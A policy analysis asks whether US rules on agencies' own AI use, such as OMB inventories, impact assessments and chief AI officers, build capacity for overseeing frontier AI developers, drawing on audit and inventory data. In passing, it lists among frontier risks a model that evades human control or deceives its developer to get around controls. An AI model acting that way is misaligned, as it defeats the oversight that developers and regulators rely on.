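# Does regulating the government's own use of AI prepare it to oversee frontier AI developers?

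## What internal-use rules are and how they could help later oversight

Internal-use rules are the rules a government sets for its own agencies when they buy or use artificial intelligence. Agencies typically have to list their AI systems, assess the risky ones before switching them on, put a named official in charge, and write certain conditions into supplier contracts. The US federal government has had such rules since a December 2020 executive order. American law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (known as frontier models), came later, with California enacting SB 53 in September 2025. Frontier oversight is the government work of testing these models, receiving reports from their developers and enforcing the developers' duties.

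President Biden clearly hoped that regulating the government's own use of AI would help prepare it to oversee frontier developers. One sentence of his *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since revoked, linked managing the risks of the government's own AI to increasing "its internal capacity to regulate". Sharkey (2025), in *Regulatory insights from governmental uses of AI*, argues that federal agencies have already had to answer many of the questions a regulator faces because they research, buy, use and build AI, and that companies may find a government with that experience more credible. Capacity here means the expertise, institutions and precedents that let a government carry out a task. Carry-over means capacity that came from internal-use rules and was then used in frontier oversight.

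Some countries lacked experience regulating their own use of AI that they could apply to overseeing developers. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that states increasingly treat AI as something to regulate in the market, but not as something to account for in their own exercise of power.

### The main rules

The US federal rules on agencies' AI use have all the usual parts. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues these rules and published the current version, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025.

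Each agency must compile an AI use case inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses. That is a large omission, since the department accounts for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, according to *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025).

Stricter rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, for instance on their rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators, keep humans in charge, offer appeals and take feedback. They must stop using any system that does not comply. The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, data, likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and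 costs. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system adds comments, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

An agency that cannot see a system's code, model or data must still test it, either by querying the service and observing the outputs or by giving the vendor test data and getting results back. This is a modest form of the outside testing that frontier models need.

Canada's impact assessment produces a score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must complete and publish the assessment before a system goes into production. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15 percent. The result places the system in one of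 four impact levels, which determine the safeguards. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent, which is Level III (high impact), but the deduction lowers it to 48 percent, which is Level II (moderate). Departments that do not know an answer must pick the lowest-scoring option, so a system looks safer when a department cannot answer a risk question.

Every US agency must also have a chief AI officer (CAIO), who is responsible for its AI use, inventory and risk controls. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An existing official, such as the chief information officer, can serve as CAIO if they have significant expertise in AI. The CAIO can issue a written waiver of a minimum practice if following it would raise the overall risk or block critical operations.

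OMB's companion memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets conditions for buying AI. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's consent. Agencies must also guard against lock-in, where leaving a vendor becomes too costly, and should seek demonstrations and tests in realistic conditions where feasible.

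Neither memorandum covers agencies' regulation of AI outside government, their assessments of an AI product whose provider is an enforcement target, or their development of general methods for testing AI. OMB's example of the last exclusion is developing methods for "red-teaming" AI capabilities, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. An agency could therefore follow every internal-use rule without practising any of these excluded activities, which closely resemble the tasks of frontier oversight.

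### What frontier oversight requires

Testing models for dangerous capabilities is the most technical of the tasks. *Executive Order 14110* listed the main concerns: a model that helps non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that automates powerful cyberattacks, or one that evades human control through deception. A pre-deployment evaluation checks for such capabilities and risks before a model's public release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center, is responsible for this work in the federal government. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concedes that much of the best testing will always happen inside companies, but argues that regulators cannot audit those companies unless they run evaluations themselves. Agencies gain useful experience from checking whether a benefits system treats claimants fairly, but they also need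 biologists to evaluate a model for bioweapons risks.

Governments also have to judge developers' safety plans. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover independent assessments, incident response and the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). Officials must be able to tell whether a plan is good or only well written, often with little evidence. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that California receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but not the underlying test data, and has no independent way to verify the summaries.

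Developers must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists what counts, including theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The officials who receive such a report need to know whether it describes a glitch or an emergency. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the EU's equivalent duty is also meant to narrow the information gap between governments and frontier developers.

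Much of this material is secret, and developers will soon stop reporting candidly to a government that leaks it. The California Legislature provided a confidential channel for the risk summaries and exempted reports from the state's public records law. Officials who have spent years publishing inventories have practised disclosing information, which is roughly the opposite of keeping it confidential.

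Enforcement has even less in common with the internal-use rules. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers. OMB's rules bind only agencies, so nobody learns how to take a well-funded company to court by applying them.

Some writers would add to these tasks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and report large data centers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes emergency response and cross-border coordination.

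### Three routes from one to the other

Internal-use rules could help later oversight most simply through staff, who learn to test, buy and question AI systems under the rules and later move to the body that oversees frontier developers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) proposed combining the two kinds of work in a US Artificial Intelligence Service, which would help agencies use AI and also understand it for their regulatory and enforcement duties.

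How much government staff learn about AI depends on the systems they work on. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020) found that agencies had built 53 percent of the profiled AI uses in-house, which is encouraging, but rated only 12 percent as highly sophisticated. Those figures predate today's models, but maintaining a simple fraud-detection model does not by itself prepare someone to test a frontier model. Fixed pay scales and slow hiring can also keep experts out of government, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Staff who acquire the skills can presumably leave for the companies.

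A second route is for lawmakers to give a frontier AI task to an existing body instead of creating a new one. California did this with its emergency office, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says the law "suddenly" made that office important for frontier AI. But an existing body can get the task for reasons unrelated to the state's own use of AI. This counts as carry-over only if the body's work under internal-use rules helped it get the task or helps it do the task.

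Lawmakers can also copy definitions and forms. Canada made this easy by publishing its questionnaire under an open licence. Upturn, a civil rights research group, told a US Senate committee that federal practice could "serve as a model" for states and businesses, but it meant how they buy and use AI, not rules for developers.

Similar rules can also be mistaken for copied ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) predicts that effective regulation will rest on documentation, evaluation standards, reporting duties and reviews. OMB's internal-use rules contain some version of each, but so do the rules for medicines and aircraft. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes registration of frontier models, which is a bit like an inventory. Such similarities are a reason to look for borrowed wording or a drafter's testimony,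 but on their own they are weak evidence of copying.

### The case for adoption, and the warning attached

Vaintrob, writing for the research group Forethought, makes a broader argument about government adoption of AI rather than the rules for its use. Vaintrob argues that a government that does not use advanced AI will be unable to respond to the problems AI causes. Events may move too fast for ordinary levels of competence, and without better compliance tools, regulators may not understand what AI companies are doing. Agencies without experienced staff will struggle to supervise their suppliers. A government that delays adoption may also have to rush it in a crisis, with less time for testing and a weaker bargaining position.

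The same essay warns against haste. Whoever controls the government's AI systems could use them to subvert government decisions, unsafe deployments could fail badly, and heavy reliance on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it.

This supports internal-use rules only if they help agencies adopt AI well. Vaintrob thinks clear policies can increase uptake in risk-averse places like government, because officials then know what they may do. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor writing on the blog Notice & Comment, feared that the Biden-era rules would do the opposite, because he saw them as inflexible procedure that could jeopardize modernization. Both could be right about different rules. Even successful adoption may help with some tasks more than others. An agency that uses AI every day should get better at sifting incident reports, but it will not learn much about testing for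 bioweapons risk from doing so.

### How the rules could do harm

Internal-use rules could leave a government worse prepared by absorbing scarce staff. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) found that parts of the checklists in Canada and Brazil, such as those on training data and security, require technical experts to complete, and that governments have too few of these experts. Vaintrob adds that overstretched agencies drop burdensome safeguards, particularly in a crisis. Absorbing staff would hurt frontier oversight only if the people filling in the forms could otherwise have been testing models. The rules can build up staff for frontier oversight only under the same condition, so a government that claims this benefit can hardly dismiss the loss.

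Another danger is that one office both promotes and polices AI. An agency's chief AI officer (CAIO) is supposed to champion AI, oversee compliance and decide on waivers. MeriTalk, a trade publication, quotes an April 2025 White House fact sheet that recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The independent reviewer for impact assessments is a partial check, but works for the same agency. An office used to promoting AI would be an awkward choice to supervise developers.

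The third harm is dependence on suppliers. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* points to $200 million Pentagon contracts for companies including the frontier developers Anthropic, Google and xAI, and warns of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. OMB tells agencies to maximize their use of American AI, which narrows their choice of suppliers. But its purchasing conditions are meant to limit lock-in, and the dependence comes more from buying AI than from the rules. Vaintrob suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. That seems sensible, but a strict separation would also make it harder for skilled staff to move between the two jobs.

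### Four questions for every case

Suppose a government publishes its first AI inventory in 2023 and opens a laboratory for testing frontier models in 2025. The laboratory hires its staff from universities and AI companies, gets its money from the science budget after a scare about bioweapons, and takes its methods from a foreign institute. A neighboring country with no inventory opens a similar laboratory the same month. In this case the inventory contributed nothing to the laboratory, although the minister credits it. If three of the testers had learned to probe commercial chatbots while assessing them for the welfare ministry, that experience would have given the laboratory some help, though the laboratory would probably have opened anyway.

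Four questions separate these situations:

1. What did agencies actually do under the internal-use rules? A published policy is weak evidence. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, decline to treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance, and the same caution applies to a CAIO's job description.
2. Which body got the frontier task, and where did its people and money come from? Staff biographies and budget lines are better evidence than an organization chart.
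3. What did lawmakers or officials copy? Shared wording counts for more than a shared idea.
4. What would probably have happened without the internal-use rules? Nobody can observe this directly. The nearest substitutes are governments that built frontier oversight without such rules, and governments that had the rules and built nothing.

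## The US federal inventories of government AI

US agencies' AI use case inventories are the clearest record of what the agencies did under their internal-use rules. They are also probably the closest thing the federal government has to a register of AI systems, so they are an obvious template to consider if it ever wants a register of frontier models.

### The rules behind the inventories

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. It set out nine principles for federal AI, such as accuracy, security and regular monitoring, and required agencies to disclose inventories of their AI uses. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into statute in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which made it harder for a later president to drop.

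In March 2024, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-24-10 to flag AI uses that were rights-impacting (affecting civil rights, privacy or access to housing, for instance) or safety-impacting (affecting human life, the environment or critical infrastructure). Agencies had to adopt safeguards for these uses by December 1, 2024 or stop using them. But the list OMB published that month contained 227 flagged uses, and OMB had granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of them, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

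The second Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025, which merged the two labels into one, "high-impact", and gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to comply. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memoranda. The new one keeps the requirements for impact assessments, testing, independent review and staff training, but drops the duties to notify the public in plain language, let people opt out and look actively for discrimination. It also exempts small pilot projects from the minimum safeguards.

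How far the threshold moved is less clear. According to Langevin, the test in both memoranda is whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the 2024 test more broadly, as whether the AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Both are probably right, since each memorandum has a general definition and a separate list of uses presumed to meet it. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era rules, objects to the newer wording. High-impact systems usually inform a human decision, so it is hard to say whether the AI was the principal basis for it, and Friedler thinks some officials could use the phrase as a loophole.

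Federal hiring shows how loosely the phrase can be interpreted. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside this stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

### Did the number of uses double?

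The government-wide inventory had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The total rose 69 percent from 2024 to 2025, but GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105 percent increase, and other outlets also wrote that the total had more than doubled.

Sources give different totals for 2024 because OMB published that year's inventory twice. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* reports that the December 2024 version had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By January 23, 2025, late submissions had raised the total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, the figure in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. GovExec compared the later total of 3,611 with the December figure. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) used the January figure but still wrote "more than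 double", which is an arithmetic mistake because 3,611 is about 1.7 times 2,133.

Much of the gap between the two versions probably came from the Justice Department. The number of flagged uses rose by 124 between December and January, and the January version lists 124 flagged uses at Justice, out of 240 in total. So the claimed doubling seems to come from comparing a list that includes the department with one that does not.

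Even 69 percent is a poor measure of how much more AI agencies were using. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's use had not changed much, and that it had started listing research and development uses after the reporting requirements changed. The 2023 figure was also probably too low. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022 in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). That is about 500 more than the 2023 figure, and agencies presumably did not abandon that many in a year.

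Some of the growth was surely real. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. A change in reporting could explain part of that, but one would expect a ninefold rise when agencies were first getting access to these tools.

### The early inventories

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, tested whether agencies had obeyed the first round of AI mandates. They identified 45 requirements in the AI in Government Act of 2020, Executive Order 13960 and an earlier order on American leadership in AI. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each requirement, and could verify fewer than 40 percent.

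They also looked for inventories at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. A search of public documents can miss work agencies did in private, so the 40 percent figure may be somewhat too low. This is a weaker explanation for the missing inventories, which agencies were supposed to make public.

The order on AI leadership told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, but Lawrence and colleagues found that around 88 percent of the agencies likely to be subject to this duty had not done so. This is their least-quoted result, and the one that bears most directly on frontier oversight. Agencies did even worse at this planning than at listing their own AI, which they also did badly. Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions and a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership.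 If they are right, the early mandates did little to build capacity and mostly revealed that it was missing.

GAO examined the quality of the inventories agencies submitted. It surveyed 23 agencies, excluding the Defense Department; 20 reported AI uses and three reported none. Only five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) lists empty fields, duplicates and inaccurate entries among them. Two inventories included items that turned out not to be AI. Agencies did not make clear whether 346 uses, more than a quarter of the total, were planned or already running.

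The number of agencies with entries rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings. But some agencies still have problems with basic governance. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### Following the same systems from year to year

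An inventory might be complete and still not be much use for keeping track of a system. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, investigated this by following individual systems from one release to the next. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over.)

Matching entries across years was difficult because the 2024 file has no identifiers, 704 entries in the 2025 file lack them, and agencies often rename their systems. The researchers first linked entries with identical or nearly identical titles. They then scored the remaining pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were, and reviewed the 186 most promising pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, though they may have missed some that agencies had substantially renamed. They compared answers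 only where the rules required one in both years, so that they would not mistake a question that no longer applied for one an agency had failed to answer.

Of the matched uses, 272 had been rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 agencies classified 228 of them as high-impact and 28 as not high-impact. The other 16 got a new label for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not. So 44 uses, about one in six, left the top category, and their agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Only 13 uses moved into it. Brookings separately matched uses by agency and name and got a similar result. It found that 85 percent of flagged uses kept the label, 32 lost it and eight gained it.

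Some of those 44 may well have belonged in a lower category, but outsiders cannot tell which. Agencies had to justify choosing the "presumed" label but not the larger step down to "not high-impact", and they gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved straight there.

The Justice Department's entry for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for looking up records about people, shows what this meant for one system. In 2024 the department labelled it rights-impacting, described its outputs, and left blank the question of whether it had done an impact assessment. In 2025 the department kept the same description of the outputs but changed the label to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", stating that the output was not a principal basis for any significant decision. The department therefore no longer had to answer the impact assessment question, though nothing in the entry suggests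 that the system or its use had changed.

The Justice Department gave the same one-sentence justification for all 32 of its uses with that label. Across all agencies, Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among 109 justifications. They also found that two Justice Department offices disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, and the Bureau of Prisons did not.

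Deciding whether a system is dangerous enough to need strict rules is the part of inventory work that most resembles frontier oversight. Officials get little practice at it by pasting the same sentence into 32 entries, which weakens the case that inventory work prepares them to oversee frontier developers.

### Answers that came and went

Whether an entry gained or lost information between 2024 and 2025 depended mainly on which agency wrote it. On four questions that agencies had to answer about the same AI uses in both years, the Justice Department accounted for 89 percent of the new answers and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for 84 percent of the answers that disappeared.

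One inventory question is whether a system has the security approval that federal information systems need. The Justice Department left it blank for every matched use in 2024 and answered it for every one in 2025. VA did the reverse, accounting for 84 of the 89 new blanks. At the Interior Department, most answers changed from yes to no. Somebody presumably reinterpreted the question, since a department would not lose most of its security approvals in a year.

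Some of the lost answers were useful. VA's Care Assessment Needs Score estimates patients' risk of hospitalization or death. In the 2024 entry for the score, VA listed the data behind it, including diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and social history. VA also named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model, and stated that the system did not involve personally identifiable information. That last answer looks odd given the medical data listed, and a reader could have asked VA about it. All three answers are blank in the 2025 entry.

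The published file may make VA look worse than it was. Das and colleagues used the government-wide file as it stood in April 2026, which did not distinguish late answers from missing ones. They note later reporting that VA completed its risk answers for most uses after that month's deadline and moved the rest to categories that did not require them.

OMB was also changing the questions. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. OMB dropped a question on whether documentation was available for review, after only 17.2 percent of entries in 2024 had reported complete documentation. It also dropped questions about whether the AI could take significant actions without direct human involvement, access to computing resources, opt-outs, and differences in performance between demographic groups. It added others, including one on whether the agency had trained the people operating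 a high-impact system. Agencies reported established training for 18.1 percent of the uses for which they had to answer that question.

The most important change for frontier models is in how agencies report commercial products. In 2024 agencies had to say for each use whether it was one of 19 common commercial tasks. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* instead lets an agency certify once that it uses AI for any of 20 such tasks, like drafting documents or generating code, unless the use is high-impact. OMB reasonably says that listing every instance of commercial AI would be impracticable. But these products are where most civil servants encounter frontier models, so the inventory records the government's most relevant experience in the least detail. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of major agencies had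 given a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in the separate commercial file, which did not collect information about the data or oversight involved.

### What improved

Agencies did fill in the form more completely over time. Among entries required to state how the agency had developed or bought the system, the share that left this blank fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3 percent in 2025. The share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44.4 percent in 2023 to 99.3 percent in 2025, although by then agencies were choosing from a list of broad types, which gave less detail than the free-text answers it replaced. The share of blank answers about demographic variables fell from 57.6 to 34.5 percent. Most agencies also kept most of their risk labels through a change of administration and of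 rules, which counts in the system's favor.

The figures on in-house development are more relevant to the question of expertise. Among 425 matched uses with an answer in both years, the share with some in-house involvement rose from 60.0 to 77.4 percent, a large change in one year. If federal employees really are building more of their AI, they are learning things they could not learn by filling out forms.

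It is hard to tell how much agencies are learning. OMB reworded the answer options between the two years, so part of the rise could come from the new wording. Among all entries required to answer, purely in-house work rose only from 31.8 to 34.1 percent, while the share combining employees and contractors rose from 11.7 to 26.1 percent. In a combined project, federal engineers might write most of the code, or just one might attend the contractor's meetings. Brookings also found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of fully deployed systems with details available. It suggests that agencies may be able to build prototypes themselves but need vendors to put them into operation.

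Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, wrote in *AI in Action* (2025) that by December 16, 2024, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. She drew these figures from the December version of the inventory, which did not yet include the 124 flagged uses at the Justice Department. These percentages are higher than the number of extensions would suggest, but the two are compatible because an agency needed an extension if it was missing even one safeguard.

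Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This does not prove that the safeguards themselves were missing. Friedler told FedScoop that VA might still be taking the same care as before, but had "a lot less confidence" in this without the published detail.

### The inventory as a template for a register of frontier models

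A register of frontier models would have to support testing models, judging safety plans and following up incidents. The table compares what those tasks require with the fields in OMB's 2025 guidance.

| A register of frontier models would need | The 2025 federal inventory has |
|---|---|
| A permanent identifier for each model and version | An identifier for each use, which agencies may delete from the public file |
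| The developer and a person to contact | Agency, bureau, email address and vendor name |
| The model's name, version and release date | The name and start date of the use, and a broad type such as generative AI |
| The computing power and data used in training | A free-text description of the data |
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | A multiple-choice answer on whether testing took place, for deployed high-impact uses |
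| Findings of an independent review | A multiple-choice answer on whether a review took place |
| Security measures for the model weights | A multiple-choice answer on security approval |
| Incident reports, with deadlines | No field |
| A dated history of changes | No field |
| Protection for sensitive details | Rules for withholding particular details from the public |

Each inventory entry describes a use of AI, while each entry in a frontier register would describe a model. Many uses can rely on the same model. GovExec, for example, counted 102 entries involving some version of Copilot. None of those entries has a field for the underlying model or its version, so an official who learned of a dangerous flaw in one model could not use the inventory to find every agency affected.

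The rule in the last row of the table is the one most worth copying. When some details of a use are sensitive, OMB tells agencies to withhold only those details and publish the rest. It also bars them from withholding information for certain reasons, such as to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. Frontier developers would have more to keep secret than most agencies do, but the same rule could stop them from withholding an entire entry because one field is confidential.

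Identifiers would be easy to fix. OMB forbids agencies to reuse the identifier of a retired use, evidently so that uses can be tracked, but it undermines this by letting agencies remove identifiers from the public file. Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a log of every change to the questions, a stated reason for each reclassification, and separate marks for answers that are late, withheld or no longer required. A frontier register would need all of this more than the inventory does, because developers update their models often and test results for one version may not apply to the next.

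Verification would be much harder. OMB works with agencies to review their submissions against the required fields, which can catch missing answers but not false ones. Auditors and academics found the errors described above by looking for them. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, suggest a check that needs no cooperation from the agencies: running public documents through software that detects AI-written text. They tried it on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. Among the American sources, the strongest signs of AI writing in 2026 came from an Army journal and the news pages of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, both part of the exempt Defense Department. The method can reveal AI use that is missing from the inventory, but such detectors make mistakes, and they cannot confirm what an entry says about safeguards. For frontier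 models, the equivalent check is to test the model, which requires access and skilled staff. An inventory office has no particular reason to have either.

The inventory offers the least guidance on penalties. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, but it faces no fine for a wrong or missing answer. The threat of a shutdown did prompt several agencies to revise their inventories around the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop reports that some added detail while others removed the high-impact label. Some removals may have been correct, but removing the label was also the easiest way to comply, since each agency classifies its own systems. A frontier developer would have far more money at stake and at least as much reason to argue that its model fell below the threshold for regulation. A register of frontier models would therefore need a threshold that officials can check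 for themselves, and penalties for developers that give false answers.

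## Chief AI officers and the federal AI workforce

If rules on the government's own use of AI have produced expertise useful for overseeing frontier developers, agencies' chief AI officers (CAIOs) and their staff are the most likely to have it.

### What the officer does

The CAIO is the agency head's senior adviser on AI and attends the meetings where the agency's leaders make decisions. The CAIO also advises the agency's finance chief on AI spending, arranges independent reviews of high-impact uses, and represents the agency in outside groups such as standard-setting bodies. The 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include the main departments, must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs the board, the CAIO is vice-chair, and its members come from offices such as cybersecurity, budget, privacy and civil rights.

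The chief AI officer's most important power is to waive safeguards that would raise overall risk or block critical operations. The officer must base each waiver on an assessment of the particular system, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and cannot delegate the decision. OMB used the same wording for the waiver test in its Biden-era and 2025 memoranda, although Langevin describes the 2025 test as more permissive.

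OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave the officer 21 duties. OMB shortened the list to 10 in 2025, partly by merging duties. The table shows the other main differences.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide that a use OMB presumes to be risky is not | Only the CAIO | Another official, who notifies the CAIO |
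| When the CAIO must send that decision to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
| Pilot projects | No exemption for real-world use | Exempt from the minimum safeguards if small, short and certified by the CAIO |
| Governance board meetings | At least two a year | No minimum |
| Lowest federal pay grade for a CAIO at smaller agencies | 15 | 14 |

### Promoting AI and policing it

The role of chief AI officers (CAIOs) changed less in April 2025 than the White House's *Fact Sheet* suggested. The *Fact Sheet* called them "change agents and AI advocates" and contrasted that role with "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". But four of their 21 duties in 2024 were already about promoting AI, including advocating its benefits to the public, and the 2025 officers must still oversee compliance. Brookings concluded at the time that the new memoranda largely reaffirmed the earlier strategy.

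*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original proposal was for a single AI officer who would balance innovation with safeguards, instead of separate officers for each. One argument for combining the roles is that an officer who dealt only with risk would have little reason to approve anything, and colleagues would probably learn to avoid them.

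The 2025 rules worsen the conflict of interest in one respect. OMB encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for a system's results also assess and accept its risks, and these are the people who most want the system to go ahead. The CAIO can overrule a decision that a use is not high-impact, but only after noticing it. The Justice Department justified 32 such decisions with the same sentence, which does not suggest close scrutiny.

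Years as a chief AI officer would teach someone to find a way to approve a system safely. That skill is useful, but an official who oversees a frontier developer also has to be willing to say no to a powerful company.

### Who got the job

Wang and colleagues, mostly from Stanford, searched public information up to October 20, 2024, for chief AI officers at 266 federal agencies. They found named officers at 80, including 33 of the 35 largest. Some of the other agencies may have told OMB about an appointment without publishing it. The team also interviewed some of the officers anonymously.

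Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 percent) held another post, most often chief information officer or chief data officer. Some said this was practical because an existing official already knew the agency's systems and a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated role, because someone with two jobs could spend much of their time answering questions from Congress, auditors and the press.

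Only one of the 80 CAIOs came from outside government, a computer science professor whom the Justice Department hired. Forty-five had worked in technology outside government, but fewer had worked in AI specifically, and three had doctorates in computer science. One interviewee felt there was too little knowledge of AI on the council where the CAIOs meet. Some agencies presumably interpreted OMB's requirement of "significant expertise in AI" loosely.

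The study's most encouraging figure is that, by October 2024, 86 percent of the large agencies had published either a plan to comply with OMB's memorandum or a statement that they did not use AI. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the poor response to the 2019 order on AI leadership. But that order called for plans to regulate AI outside government, while the 2024 plans covered agencies' own use, so the improvement is weak evidence that agencies got better at planning to regulate companies.

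The plans also show that many CAIOs had little organizational support. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 37 mentioned a governance body, but only five described setting up a dedicated AI team and another seven planned to expand one. Twenty-five had written internal guidance on generative AI, and nine explained how their safeguards for it worked in practice. Two thirds reported barriers to using AI responsibly, commonly a lack of money or skilled staff. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement.

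The budgets were also small. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that requested money for their CAIO's office for fiscal year 2025 asked for $270,000 on average. That is less than two salaries at the top of the main federal pay scale, which was $195,200 in 2025 (Mahmood 2026, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). Defense requested $435 million for its digital and AI office. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the CAIO, and none except Defense asked for more than nine. Wang and colleagues caution that agencies may pay for AI work out of general technology budgets, so actual spending could be higher. Even so, most of these offices were probably too small to employ many specialists.

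Since then it has become harder to find out who the officers are. The Biden administration listed them on AI.gov, but the list was gone by mid-2025, when FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of the roughly two dozen officers on the council. At least 13 of them had another technology or data post. The Justice and Interior departments declined to name their officers.

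GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated in October 2026, covers 25 agencies. It lists the officer as "Unknown" at six of them, including Homeland Security, Justice and Energy, and describes seven other officers as acting. Some of the "Unknown" posts may be held by people the publication could not identify. But the professor who held the Justice Department post left in early 2025, and frequent turnover makes it hard for an office to build expertise.

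Some of these officials now have the title "chief super intelligence officer". In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some agencies still use the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new title does not mean that these officials work on more advanced AI than before.

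### Hiring and losses

Executive Order 14110 also started a hiring drive, the AI Talent Surge. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, let agencies skip many of the usual steps when recruiting for AI jobs. According to Langevin, the drive brought at least 200 experts into government. That count includes "AI-enabling" staff such as product managers, so the number who could test a model was presumably lower.

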